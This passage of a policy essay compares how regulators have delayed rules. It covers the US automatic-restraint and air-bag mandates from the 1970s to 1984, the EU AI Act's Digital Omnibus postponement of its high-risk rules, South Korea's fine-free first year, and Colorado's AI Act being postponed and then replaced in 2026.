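Brock Adams, President Carter's transportation secretary, reopened the question within four months and issued a mandate in June 1977. He argued that people had hated the interlock because it required them to act, and that Coleman had therefore drawn the wrong lesson from it. The agreements with the carmakers lapsed, and when Adams asked the companies to honour them anyway, Ford refused.

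Congress then had sixty days to reject the rule. A House resolution to do so attracted 162 co-sponsors, but the committee shelved it by a close vote, and the Senate defeated a similar resolution by 65 to 31. This was the closest thing to a test of the forecast Coleman had made ten months earlier, and the rejection he feared did not happen. But Democrats controlled Congress and the White House, and drivers would not see the effects for four years, so the votes did not show how drivers would react to the equipment.

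Joan Claybrook, the new head of NHTSA, had recommended starting in September 1980, but Adams chose September 1981. Claybrook later recalled that his staff worried about starting in the middle of the Senate campaign he was planning for 1980. Two of her senior colleagues thought the manufacturers needed the extra year for design and tooling, but four major air-bag suppliers had said 1980 was feasible.

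The Pacific Legal Foundation sued, arguing that Adams had ignored public reaction, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued, arguing that he had waited too long. Adams had claimed that public acceptance was not one of the criteria the law required him to apply. Wright disagreed because the law required safety standards to be "practicable" and to meet the need for safety, and a standard fails both tests if motorists disable the equipment, as they had disabled the interlock.

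Wright nevertheless upheld the rule, because Adams had explained why he expected little resistance and the evidence supported him. Owners of the roughly 65,000 cars with automatic belts already on the road were using about 80% of the belts. Wright also rejected Nader's complaint. The law required a standard to start within a year unless the secretary showed good cause for another date, and Wright accepted that manufacturers needed time to prepare and the public needed time to understand the change. He saw no solid evidence that politics had set the date, though Claybrook's recollection, published much later, suggests that it may have played a part.

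The ruling required regulators to consider public reaction because it affects whether equipment will protect anyone. Under this decision, regulators have a reason to change a device if they expect motorists to cut its wires, but not if they expect only complaints. Coleman mainly worried about a veto by Congress, and the court did not say how much weight a regulator may give to that.

### Rescission, *State Farm* and the 1984 compromise

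Adams's deferral passed all four tests for telling a delay from abandonment. The requirement stayed the same, its dates were fixed, the manufacturers' need for more time was temporary, and NHTSA planned to monitor their preparations. The rule still did not survive, because the first date fell seven months after Ronald Reagan became president. Under Claybrook's timetable, large-car makers would have been complying before the 1980 election.

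Supporters had one more chance in late 1980, when Claybrook and Senator John Warner backed a compromise bill that would have required large manufacturers to offer air bags on some models. A statute would have been harder for the next administration to remove than a regulation. The House defeated the bill by three votes in December, and a senator blocked Warner and Claybrook's revised version. Nader refused to help because the bill also weakened a standard for bumpers.

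In April 1981 Drew Lewis, Reagan's transportation secretary, postponed the rule for large cars by a year. Car sales were low and 200,000 car workers were unemployed. In October Raymond Peck, the new head of NHTSA, rescinded the whole requirement. He said manufacturers planned to comply by fitting automatic belts in 99% of cars, and that most of these belts would be easy to detach. Once people had detached them, he reasoned, they would use them no more than ordinary belts, and the rule would cost about $1 billion a year for little return. He added that non-detachable belts might provoke another public backlash.

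The manufacturers had chosen to comply with detachable belts, their weakest option, and Peck treated that choice as a reason to abolish the rule. He said he could get air bags into cars by persuasion. By 1985 that effort had produced an order for 5,000 Ford cars with air bags for government fleets and a plan to fit air bags to as many as 500 police cars. Mercedes-Benz had by then begun offering air bags in the United States.

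The insurer State Farm sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court held unanimously that NHTSA had not given good enough reasons for dropping the rule, above all because it had never considered simply requiring air bags. Justice White wrote in the opinion, which Albaum quotes at length, that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost." Five justices also rejected NHTSA's argument about detachable belts, because an automatic belt stays connected until someone deliberately disconnects it. They would not accept without proof that drivers would react to non-detachable belts as they had to the interlock.

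The Court told NHTSA to reconsider but did not put the rule back into force. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the other four justices, added that a new administration may reasonably give public resistance more weight than the last one did. So a government can still retreat when it expects a backlash, but it has to support its forecast and consider whether changing the rule would work better than ending it.

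In 1984, Elizabeth Dole, who had replaced Lewis, issued a new requirement that manufacturers phase in automatic protection from the 1987 model year and have it in every car by the 1990 model year. The requirement might lapse if, by April 1989, two-thirds of Americans lived under state laws requiring them to wear seat belts.

That clause gave the rule's opponents a reason to promote a different protection, seat-belt laws. The industry set up a group called Traffic Safety Now and lobbied hard for them. It missed the two-thirds target, so the requirement stood, but by 1992 states with 93% of the population had belt laws. Manufacturers first complied with automatic belts, which were awkward and unreliable. Within a few years most had switched to air bags, which customers wanted by then.

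Public attitudes had also begun to shift before Dole acted. In the late 1970s, Claybrook thought belt laws for adults were hopeless, so NHTSA promoted laws for children. After Tennessee passed the first, IIHS found that child-seat use there rose from 8% to 29%. More than thirty states considered similar laws in 1980. In 1982, General Motors advertised its cars' injury records, which no American manufacturer had done before in the mass media.

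### Lives lost to the delays

The best available figures are official forecasts from the time, so any total is rough. When Adams issued his rule, the department estimated that automatic protection in every car would prevent about 9,000 deaths a year. It assumed that about three-quarters of cars would have air bags, that nearly all of them would be in working order, and that people would use 60% of automatic belts. In 1981 NHTSA cut the estimate to between 750 and 7,500, because it now expected detachable belts in almost every car and did not know how many people would wear them.

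Each year of delay puts another year's worth of new cars on the road without the protection. Over the lifetime of those cars, the number of additional deaths roughly equals the number of lives the rule would save in one year once every car complied. Dole's dates were five to six years later than Adams's. Multiplying those years by the 1981 estimate gives between about 4,000 and 45,000 additional deaths.

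The lower half of that range is more plausible. The high figures depend on most people leaving detachable belts connected, and the department may also have overrated air bags. In the small fleet of cars that had them, five people had died in frontal crashes, while the department's estimates implied no more than one death. Wright thought the sample was too small to be conclusive, and several of those crashes were so severe that no restraint would have helped. The lowest figures look too low, because surveys after the rule took effect generally found that automatic belts raised belt use.

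Counting from the original 1975 deadline would make the total far larger, but it would be unfair. General Motors said in 1975 that it needed four years to equip all its models, and even if it exaggerated, no manufacturer could have met that deadline.

Ending the interlock also sacrificed some safety. In August 1974 NHTSA estimated that interlocks in every car would prevent 7,000 deaths a year. In December, after the ban, it estimated that belts with a simple reminder would prevent 2,700. The difference of about 4,300 lives a year probably overstates the loss, because NHTSA had changed some of its assumptions between the two estimates and owners were already disconnecting the device.

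There was also one real argument for delay. In the 1970s carmakers warned that inflating air bags could hurt children sitting too close, and both NHTSA and IIHS played down the danger. Passenger air bags later injured children and small adults, and manufacturers had to redesign them. Coleman's trial might have revealed the problem sooner, since at least half of its cars were to have air bags for everyone in the front seat.

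### Which did more harm, enforcing early or deferring repeatedly?

The interlock did lasting damage to safety regulation. Because of it, Congress gave itself a veto over air-bag rules, Coleman expected defeat, and Peck could still cite it in 1981. Albaum writes that the reaction affected air-bag regulation for ten years. The Transportation Research Board found that regulators and carmakers were still wary of intrusive belt technology three decades later. If this account is right, NHTSA should have tried the device in private cars and won some public support before making it compulsory.

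But the interlock existed only because the White House had already put off air bags, and that delay made air bags harder to require later. With no mandate expected, suppliers stopped investing and manufacturers had little reason to promote the bags. Officials then cited poor sales as evidence that the public did not want them. Each new deadline also left time for another recession or election to disrupt the plan.

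The votes of October 1977 help separate the two effects. Until then, fear of another public revolt was a serious obstacle to the air-bag rule. There was no comparable revolt afterwards, but automatic protection still took another twelve years to reach every new car because of the long lead time, the slump in car sales, the change of president and the lawsuits that followed. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection by two to one over laws or devices that forced them to buckle up. So repeated deferral probably did more harm to air bags than the interlock had.

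Early enforcement of a poorly tested device better explains the interlock's failure, though waiting alone might not have saved it. IIHS later tested a gentler version that locked the gearshift until the driver buckled up. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, about 80% of participants found it acceptable, but only 32% favoured one that blocked the ignition, as the 1974 design did. The participants were a small group of volunteers, but most did not favour the 1974 design even decades after belts had become normal, which suggests that NHTSA needed a different device more than a later date.

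## The EU AI Act: postponed high-risk rules and postponed fines

The European Union postponed the central part of its AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems, before they took effect, so legislators could not learn from how people reacted to living under them. Most opposition came from companies, and the official reason for the delay was that neither companies nor authorities were ready. The duties for developers of large AI models started on time, but the EU could not fine those developers for the first year.

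The postponed rules cover high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* describes two kinds. Stand-alone systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, in eight areas that include hiring, education, policing, border control and essential services. Other systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside check under EU safety law, such as some medical devices.

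The high-risk rules would apply, for example, to a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Before selling the software, the company would have to look for risks such as bias, control the quality of its data, document how the system works, make human oversight possible, and test that the system is accurate and secure. It would then have to watch for problems after the sale. Employers who use the software would also have duties.

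### From a refused pause to a delay

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, and those for high-risk systems built into products in August 2027.

Legislators wrote the duties in general terms and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. These standards are late, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. In May 2023 the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and then a new one in August 2025.

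In July 2025 the heads of several dozen European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. The standards bodies then missed their second deadline, and on November 19 the Commission proposed a delay. Because of the missed deadline, the reversal does not prove that the Commission gave in to pressure, but companies could still reasonably conclude that asking had done them no harm.

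The European Commission proposed the delay in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill that amends many provisions at once. Parliament approved an amended version on June 16, 2026, and the Council, which represents the national governments, followed on June 29. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for systems in products.

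The EU published the omnibus on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect three days later, six days before the original rules for stand-alone systems would have started. For eight months, the maker of the hiring software had to choose between paying to be ready by August and counting on a delay. The companies that counted on a delay were right, which gives others a reason to do the same before the next deadline.

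### Why the EU waited

The official reason for the delay is that preparations were unfinished. The standards were late, and the Commission missed its February 2026 date for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The National Law Review adds that member states were struggling to appoint enforcers. This reason is well documented, and it would no longer apply once the preparations were finished. But the Commission, the member states and the standards bodies were responsible for the lateness, and only they could end it.

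A lack of preparation is also a better reason for delaying some duties than others. Some systems need approval from an outside body before their makers can sell them, and if no such body exists, the duty amounts to a ban. But among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, need this approval. The maker of hiring software would assess its own product and could do so without a harmonised standard, though it would spend more and be less certain of having done enough.

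The Commission also cited savings, estimating that the whole package, including the delay, would save between €297 million and €433 million, or less than one euro per EU resident. It published no estimate of the harm the delay might allow. It also carried out no formal impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. But it could have compared a shorter delay, a year without fines, or a delay only for systems that need outside approval.

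The Commission's proposal was also part of a programme to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and lighten the burden on business. Because these aims are long-term, they support easing the law more than delaying it.

The evidence of American pressure is weaker. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites media reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied Brussels to ease the rules, and that Washington had raised concerns about their effect on innovation. Neither the proposal nor the final law lists such pressure as a reason, though officials would have gained little by admitting it. American pressure may have mattered, but the public record doesn't show how much.

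Missing standards can explain why the dates moved, but not why legislators also changed how the Act covers machinery and its staff training requirements. Legislators more likely made those changes because of cost and competitiveness.

### The readiness trigger and the fixed dates

The Commission had proposed issuing a decision once companies had enough support in the form of standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines. The high-risk rules would have started after a transition period following that decision. If the decision never came, the rules would have started anyway on a final date, which was the end of 2027 for stand-alone systems.

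Parliament and the Council removed the trigger and made December 2, 2027 the only date for stand-alone systems. Because the Commission's plan had a final date, the trigger could have shortened the delay but never lengthened it. For example, if the standards bodies finished their work in January 2027, the trigger could have brought the rules for hiring software into force before December. The rules can no longer start early, but companies know exactly when they must be ready.

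The trigger could have failed in two opposite ways because the Commission would have been judging its own preparations. Under pressure from industry, it could have withheld the decision until the final date, even if good standards were available. Or it could have tried to end an embarrassing delay by declaring companies ready based on its guidelines alone, which would have left them nearly as uncertain as they were in 2026. Companies also send experts to the committees that write the standards, so some people who would gain from a late start would have had influence over its timing.

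A fixed date fails if the preparations aren't finished by then, as happened with the original date. The omnibus calls on the Commission to have standards and guidance in place "in due time" but provides no remedy if it doesn't. If the standards are still missing in the autumn of 2027, companies can repeat the argument that worked in 2025, and legislators can change the date again, as Colorado's legislators did before replacing their AI law altogether.

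The Commission's final date had the same weakness. If the standards aren't ready by late 2027, the EU would have to choose under either design between enforcing the rules without them and postponing again. The trigger would have worked better only if preparations went well, and the standards bodies' record gave legislators little reason to expect that.

### Systems sold before the new dates

For some systems the delay may be permanent. Article 111 of the original Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market by August 2, 2026, unless their makers later changed the design significantly. Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* points out that the proposal moved this cut-off along with the start date, and the final law does the same. Hiring software that reaches the market in the sixteen months between the old date and the new one can therefore stay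 outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. For systems in products, the cut-off seems to move two years, from August 2026 to August 2028, although the duties start only one year later than planned.

The exemption can also cover units sold after the cut-off. According to the law's introductory recitals, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model by then can keep selling it without meeting any additional requirement, as long as the design stays the same. A manufacturer could sell one unit in the last month before the rules start and thousands more in the following years.

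The number of systems that stay exempt depends on how often their designs change. A company that replaces the AI model behind its hiring tool may well lose the exemption within a few years, while a medical device can keep the same design for much longer. The exemption also gives makers a reason to delay large improvements, including ones that would make a system safer.

Exempting older products is defensible because checking the training data of a system designed years earlier can cost more than it is worth, and safety rules usually apply to new goods. The American rule on automatic protection also exempted old cars, but it applied to every new car, even if the design had been on sale for years. The EU's exemption is more generous because it includes new copies of an old design.

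Legislators set a deadline for some older systems. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. Older systems that generate text, images, audio or video must start marking their output as artificial by December 2, 2026. So a person whose benefit claim goes through an older system should have the Act's protection by 2030, but a job applicant ranked by a private employer's older system may never have it. Data-protection and discrimination law still cover both people.

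### Other changes in the omnibus

Besides the delay, the omnibus weakened some duties, moved one group of products under a different law and added new bans.

| Part of the AI Act | Before the omnibus | After the omnibus | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Rules start August 2, 2026 | Rules start December 2, 2027 | Deferral, with a lasting exemption for unchanged older systems |
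| High-risk systems in products | Rules start August 2, 2027 | Rules start August 2, 2028 | Deferral, with the same exemption |
| AI in machinery | The Act's high-risk rules apply directly | Machinery law must contain matching requirements by August 2, 2028 | Replacement |
| Staff training in AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level of knowledge | Companies must take measures to support its development | Softening |
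| Systems in high-risk areas that their makers judge not to be high-risk | Full entry in a public database | Shorter entry | Softening |
| Marking the output of older content generators | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2026 | Deferral |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 | Addition |

Machinery was among the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026). Supporters of the change argued that manufacturers would otherwise have to follow two overlapping sets of safety rules. The protection formally remains, because the Commission must write the Act's main high-risk requirements into machinery law in time for August 2028. Factory workers lose little if it meets that deadline, but if it is late again, they will face a gap in protection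 that workers around other products won't.

Legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether many systems in products are high-risk. A system now has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce danger, and the definition leaves out systems meant solely for convenience or better performance. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 had counted software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently as a safety component, because a malfunction could cause a fire or carbon monoxide poisoning. Whether such software stays high-risk will depend on how authorities treat a part that has no safety purpose but is dangerous when it fails. The final law changes which systems the Act regulates, although the Commission had said that its proposal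 would not.

On other points, Parliament and the Council were stricter than the Commission. The Commission had wanted to replace companies' training duty with one on governments, and to stop requiring database entries for systems that their makers judge not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council kept both duties in weaker form. They also gave older content generators four months to start marking their output, instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

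The new bans weaken the argument that duties must wait for standards. They cover systems designed to produce the forbidden images, as well as general systems that could foreseeably produce them and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. No harmonised standard defines those safeguards. Legislators listed examples, such as training a model to refuse and filtering its output, and gave companies about four months to comply. The bans are much narrower than the high-risk rules, so companies have less to work out, but legislators still accepted a general duty without a technical standard when they thought the harm was urgent.

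### Supporters and critics of the delay

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president who presented the proposal, said the aim was to have standards and guidelines in place first, and that the EU was not backing down from its rules. The strongest case for the delay compares the new timetable with what would probably have happened in August 2026. Some countries would have had no working authority. Small companies would have paid lawyers to guess what the law required, and regulators in different countries might have reached different answers. A chaotic start could have given opponents an example to use for years, as the interlock did. Freshfields told its clients that the postponed obligations had not changed, and warned them not to treat the extra time as a reason to wait.

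The Commission's argument for delay is weaker than William Coleman's forecast that Congress would overturn an air-bag rule. The Commission predicted higher costs and slower innovation, but did not claim that enforcing on time would lead to repeal or mass evasion. At worst, if the rules had started in August, many countries would not have enforced them for a while, but the rules would still have put some pressure on companies through their contracts and insurers.

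The EU's data-protection authorities were the most prominent official critics. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion in January 2026. They acknowledged the practical problems but insisted that simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* reports that they worried about the effect of a delay while the technology was changing quickly. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some of the duties.

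Their suggestion was good because the duties differ in how much they depend on standards. The maker of hiring software can document how its system works and tell employers about its limits without an agreed European method, but measuring whether the system is accurate enough is harder without one. Legislators could have started the first kind of duty in 2026 and postponed the second. The rules that apply in the meantime protect job applicants less than the postponed duties would. Some practices have been illegal since February 2025, and since August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but nobody has to check the software that ranks applicants.

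Campaign groups have focused on who influences the rules. UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates Siemens chair’s appointment as AI envoy*, which relays reporting by Politico Europe, names Siemens as one of the main supporters of taking machinery out of the Act. The Commission has since appointed the chair of Siemens' supervisory board, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as its unpaid envoy for industrial AI. The European Ombudsman, who investigates misconduct by EU institutions, opened an inquiry after Transparency International, Corporate Europe Observatory and other groups complained. A researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory said Snabe had a direct financial interest in looser AI rules. The Commission replied that his report would be open to public scrutiny. The appointment supports the groups' complaint that companies have easier access to the Commission than the people the rules protect, but it is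 not evidence that Siemens wrote the machinery clause.

### Duties without fines in the EU and South Korea

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Its duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or fine developers until August 2, 2026. Fines can now reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

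The EU brought these duties into force without any harmonised standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, according to the European Parliament's timeline. It instead pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which explains how to comply but does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, and Meta publicly refused. Meta still had to obey the law, but for a year it did not risk a fine for breaking it.

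The fine-free year mainly produced a written code describing what compliance should look like, which most of the leading developers publicly committed to follow. Signing the code doesn't prove that a company follows it, and there was no official check until enforcement began in August 2026. But the fine-free year ended on the date the law had set, even though legislators were rewriting much of the Act that summer.

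The high-risk rules would have been harder to introduce this way. General-purpose models come from a few developers, most with large legal departments, and the Commission alone supervises them. High-risk systems come from many more companies, often small ones, and 27 countries supervise them. A small firm that is unsure what the law means may worry about contracts and lawsuits even when it faces no fine. These are good reasons to give small firms more help or more time, but less convincing reasons to exempt a large company selling hiring software across Europe.

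South Korea put its whole AI law, usually called the AI Basic Act, into force on January 22, 2026, but suspended the penalties. According to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the government would not investigate or penalise companies for at least a year, and would run a support desk to help them work out whether the law covered them. The Korea Herald's *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI* found that weeks before the law took effect, many companies still did not know what it required, and officials had not finished the detailed rules.

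A year like this suits a confused industry because companies have a reason to ask questions and won't be fined for a wrong guess. The Korean version has weaknesses that the EU's did not. The government can extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions, so officials have no fixed date by which they must begin enforcing. Further delay in Europe could become a reason for Korea to delay too. And because the government suspended investigations as well as fines, it has given up one way of learning who complies.

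The penalties it is withholding are also small. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), a trivial sum for a company the size of Google, and it applies only to a company that ignores an order to correct a violation. *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) explains that only companies providing AI services can face penalties, not ordinary users.

In January 2026 the government believed that no existing model anywhere met the law's threshold for safety duties, and that no domestic service counted as "high-impact". The law's main immediate effect was therefore to require labels on AI-generated content. Withholding fines thus had little downside, but the first year also provides little evidence of whether developers of the most capable models would obey safety duties without fines. Fines are withheld until January 2027 at the earliest, so by late 2026 no company had faced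 one, and the government had not yet had to show that it would impose one.

### Preparations by late 2026

The omnibus meets most of the criteria for a deferral rather than an abandonment, because its dates are fixed and the main reason for the delay can stop applying. However, it is uncertain whether anyone will finish the preparations.

One harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, eighteen months after the first deadline. It covers quality management, or how a company organises its internal controls. The others were still in development, so the maker of hiring software had no agreed way to show, for example, that its data was good enough. On November 27 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how these standards are written (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This would help outsiders see whether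 the committees are on schedule and who is influencing them.

The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026, three and a half months late. Guidelines on combining the Act with existing product-safety law are due by August 1, 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by September 2. Even if the Commission meets the September deadline, companies selling stand-alone systems will have only three months to use the guidance before their duties begin.

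The first omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication, so a second postponement on the same timetable would have to be proposed by about April 2027.

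## Colorado's AI Act: postponed, then replaced

Colorado postponed its AI law for five months in 2025 and replaced it in 2026, before it applied to anyone. The law covered many of the same systems as the EU's high-risk rules, and Colorado, like the EU, set a fixed new date. But its legislators then dropped the law's main duty, so the case helps show whether delaying a requirement leads to losing it.

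### What the 2024 act would have required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differences in how an AI system treats or affects people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. It applied to systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It placed some duties on developers, who make the systems, and others on deployers, the businesses that use them.

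Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination. This standard is flexible, but the act presumed that companies had met it if they carried out the act's more specific duties.

The most demanding of those duties fell on deployers, which had to run a risk-management programme with named staff and procedures for finding and reducing discrimination. They also had to write an impact assessment for each system or group of similar systems, update it every year, and redo it within 90 days of a major change. Each assessment had to cover whether the system might discriminate and what the business had done about it. A deployer that discovered its system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

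Businesses with fewer than fifty employees could skip the programme and the assessments under certain conditions. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the enforcement provisions were very weak, but that the bill was as good as he could have hoped for.

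### A law its own supporters promised to change

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on May 17, 2024, with a letter warning that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation. Some people at the Capitol had expected a veto, but Polis had said earlier that month that he was comfortable with the bill because it would not take effect until February 2026, which left "ample time for any improvements." The late start may therefore have saved the act. Polis also urged industry leaders and others to use that time to "fine tune" the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

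A week after the signing, industry groups wrote to Polis that most of their concerns remained unaddressed (AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024)). On June 13, less than a month after the signing, the State of Colorado (2024) published an open letter from Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would enforce the act, and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored it. They promised to revise the act before it took effect and said they were open to delaying it. They wanted a narrower definition of AI, lighter burdens on small businesses, and investigations after the fact instead of advance disclosure. The letter gave companies little reason to prepare for the act as signed.

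In April 2025, Rodriguez introduced a revision that would have removed the duty of reasonable care (McDermott Will & Emery, *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*) and delayed the most expensive duties until 2027. Technology companies still opposed it, and consumer groups objected that developers were dictating the scope of their own regulation (The Sum & Substance, *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*). On May 5, at Rodriguez's request, a Senate committee voted 5 to 2 to shelve the bill. A lobbyist for the state's trade unions told the committee that the industry had turned down 90% of what it wanted (The Colorado Sun, 2025).

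That day Polis, Weiser and four other senior Democrats asked legislators to postpone the act to January 2027. An attempt the following night failed after Representative Brianna Titone, another of the act's sponsors, held the floor against it.

### Five more months

In August 2025 Polis added the act to the agenda of a special session he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. Simon describes four competing bills in *Colorado's AI Act* and cites an Axios Denver count of roughly 150 lobbyists working on Rodriguez's bill alone. A committee rejected outright repeal by 3 to 2 on the first day of the session.

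Rodriguez wanted to replace the act with a shorter law on disclosure. Negotiators had a tentative deal by Sunday, August 24, but it fell apart on Monday over who should pay when an AI system discriminates. Rodriguez's bill included joint and several liability, under which a victim could collect the full damages from either the developer or the deployer. He withdrew that provision too late to save the deal. He then replaced the text of his bill with a delay of the act's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

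Titone took her name off the bill, telling The Colorado Sun (2025) that she would not support "kicking the can down the road." Michael Carter, a Democrat who had sponsored a rival, industry-backed bill, asked for "breathing room" to get the law right. Neither side claimed that businesses needed five months to finish their impact assessments.

Simon argued afterwards that the act had proved resilient because all its duties had survived, and that wholesale changes would be practically impossible so close to the new deadline. Legislators made such changes less than nine months later. Simon had based his judgment on the provisions still in the text, but the governor, the attorney general and the sponsor all still wanted a different law.

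### The xAI lawsuit and the replacement

A working group convened by Polis published a proposed revision on March 17, 2026. On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the act on four constitutional grounds (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). xAI argued that the act would force the company to change what Grok says, regulated conduct outside Colorado, was too vague, and was unfair because it exempted efforts to increase diversity. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

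The vagueness claim looks overstated. xAI complained that the act left "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination" undefined, but the act defined both at length. It did not define "historical discrimination", which the diversity exemption relied on. Defending the act was awkward for the state because xAI could quote the act's critics in government. According to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), the complaint cited the reservations of Polis and five other leading Democrats, including Weiser, the defendant.

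On April 27 a federal court issued a temporary restraining order that stopped the state from enforcing the act while the case continued (Scace, 2026, in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Such an order is not a ruling on whether a law is constitutional. Lowenstein Sandler reports that Weiser also confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer.

Legislators received Rodriguez's replacement bill on May 1 and passed it on May 12, and Polis signed it two days later. Its co-sponsors included Titone, who had fought the delays, and Mark Baisley, the Republican who had sponsored the repeal bill in August. The rewrite was already under way when xAI sued, three weeks after the working group published its proposal, but the lawsuit probably made legislators more eager to finish.

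### What the new law dropped, kept and added

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that uses personal data to help make important decisions about people.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No separate duty, but older anti-discrimination law still applies | Dropped |
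| Risk-management programme | Required of most deployers | None | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | At first use, every year and after major changes | None | Dropped |
| Reporting discovered discrimination | To the attorney general within 90 days | None | Dropped |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, data, limits, and how the developer tested for bias | Uses, data, limits and instructions | Kept without the bias testing |
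| Notice before a decision | Sent directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough | Kept, weaker |
| Explanation of a rejection | Main reasons, the system's role and the data used | The decision and the system's role within 30 days, with data sources on request | Kept, weaker |
| Correcting personal data | Required | Required | Kept |
| Human review of a rejection | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can overrule the system | Kept, with a new standard |
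| Chance to fix a violation | A defence for companies that found and fixed it themselves | Usually 60 days' warning before a case, until 2030 | Added |
| Sharing of blame | None | Courts divide fault between developer and deployer in discrimination cases | Added |

The new law also voids contract clauses that make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination. A software vendor, for example, can no longer use its contract to make the employers who buy its product cover the vendor's share of the damages. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately. Developers did not get everything they wanted on liability, but the law exempts them if a deployer uses their system in a way they never intended.

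Suppose a 58-year-old accountant applies for a job at a Denver company with 200 employees. The company uses purchased software to rank applicants. The software has learned to favour recent graduates, so it ranks her near the bottom, and the company rejects her.

The 2024 act would have required the software's developer to tell the company how it had tested for bias. The company would have had to assess whether the software might discriminate, and a competent assessment should have caught the preference for recent graduates before she applied. If the assessment missed it, the company would have had to give her its main reasons for rejecting her and let her appeal, with a human reviewer if feasible.

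Under the 2026 law, the company can tell her about the software through a notice beside the application form. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe the decision and the software's role in it. She can then ask what kinds of data the software used, correct any errors, and request a human review. But the right to correct errors does not cover scores or predictions, and her graduation date is accurate, so the review is her only real remedy under this law. The company can refuse if a review would not be commercially reasonable, and such refusals may be common when thousands of people apply.

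If she gets a review, the reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and cannot simply default to the software's ranking. She can also sue for age discrimination, as she could have before either law. But she cannot see from her own rejection that the software ranks older people lower in general, and this law does not require anyone to check. It therefore does little for older applicants who never ask for a review.

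### Did the delay cause the loss?

The postponement to June gave opponents of the act a full legislative session to replace it before anyone had tried to follow it. The 2026 session began on January 14, only eighteen days before the act's original start date, and the working group didn't publish its proposal until March. Without the postponement, the act would probably have taken effect unless a court had stepped in. Companies would have started assessing their systems, and some would have found the work easier than they feared. Once they had paid for that work, they would have had less reason to fight the rest of the law.

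The main evidence against blaming the postponement for the act's replacement is that efforts to revise the act began earlier. Industry groups had organised within a week of the signing, and the three officials promised a revision three weeks after that. In April 2025, four months before the postponement, Rodriguez offered to give up the duty of reasonable care. Even without the postponement, legislators could have replaced the act after it took effect, and an attorney general who had asked for a delay might not have enforced it strictly in the meantime.

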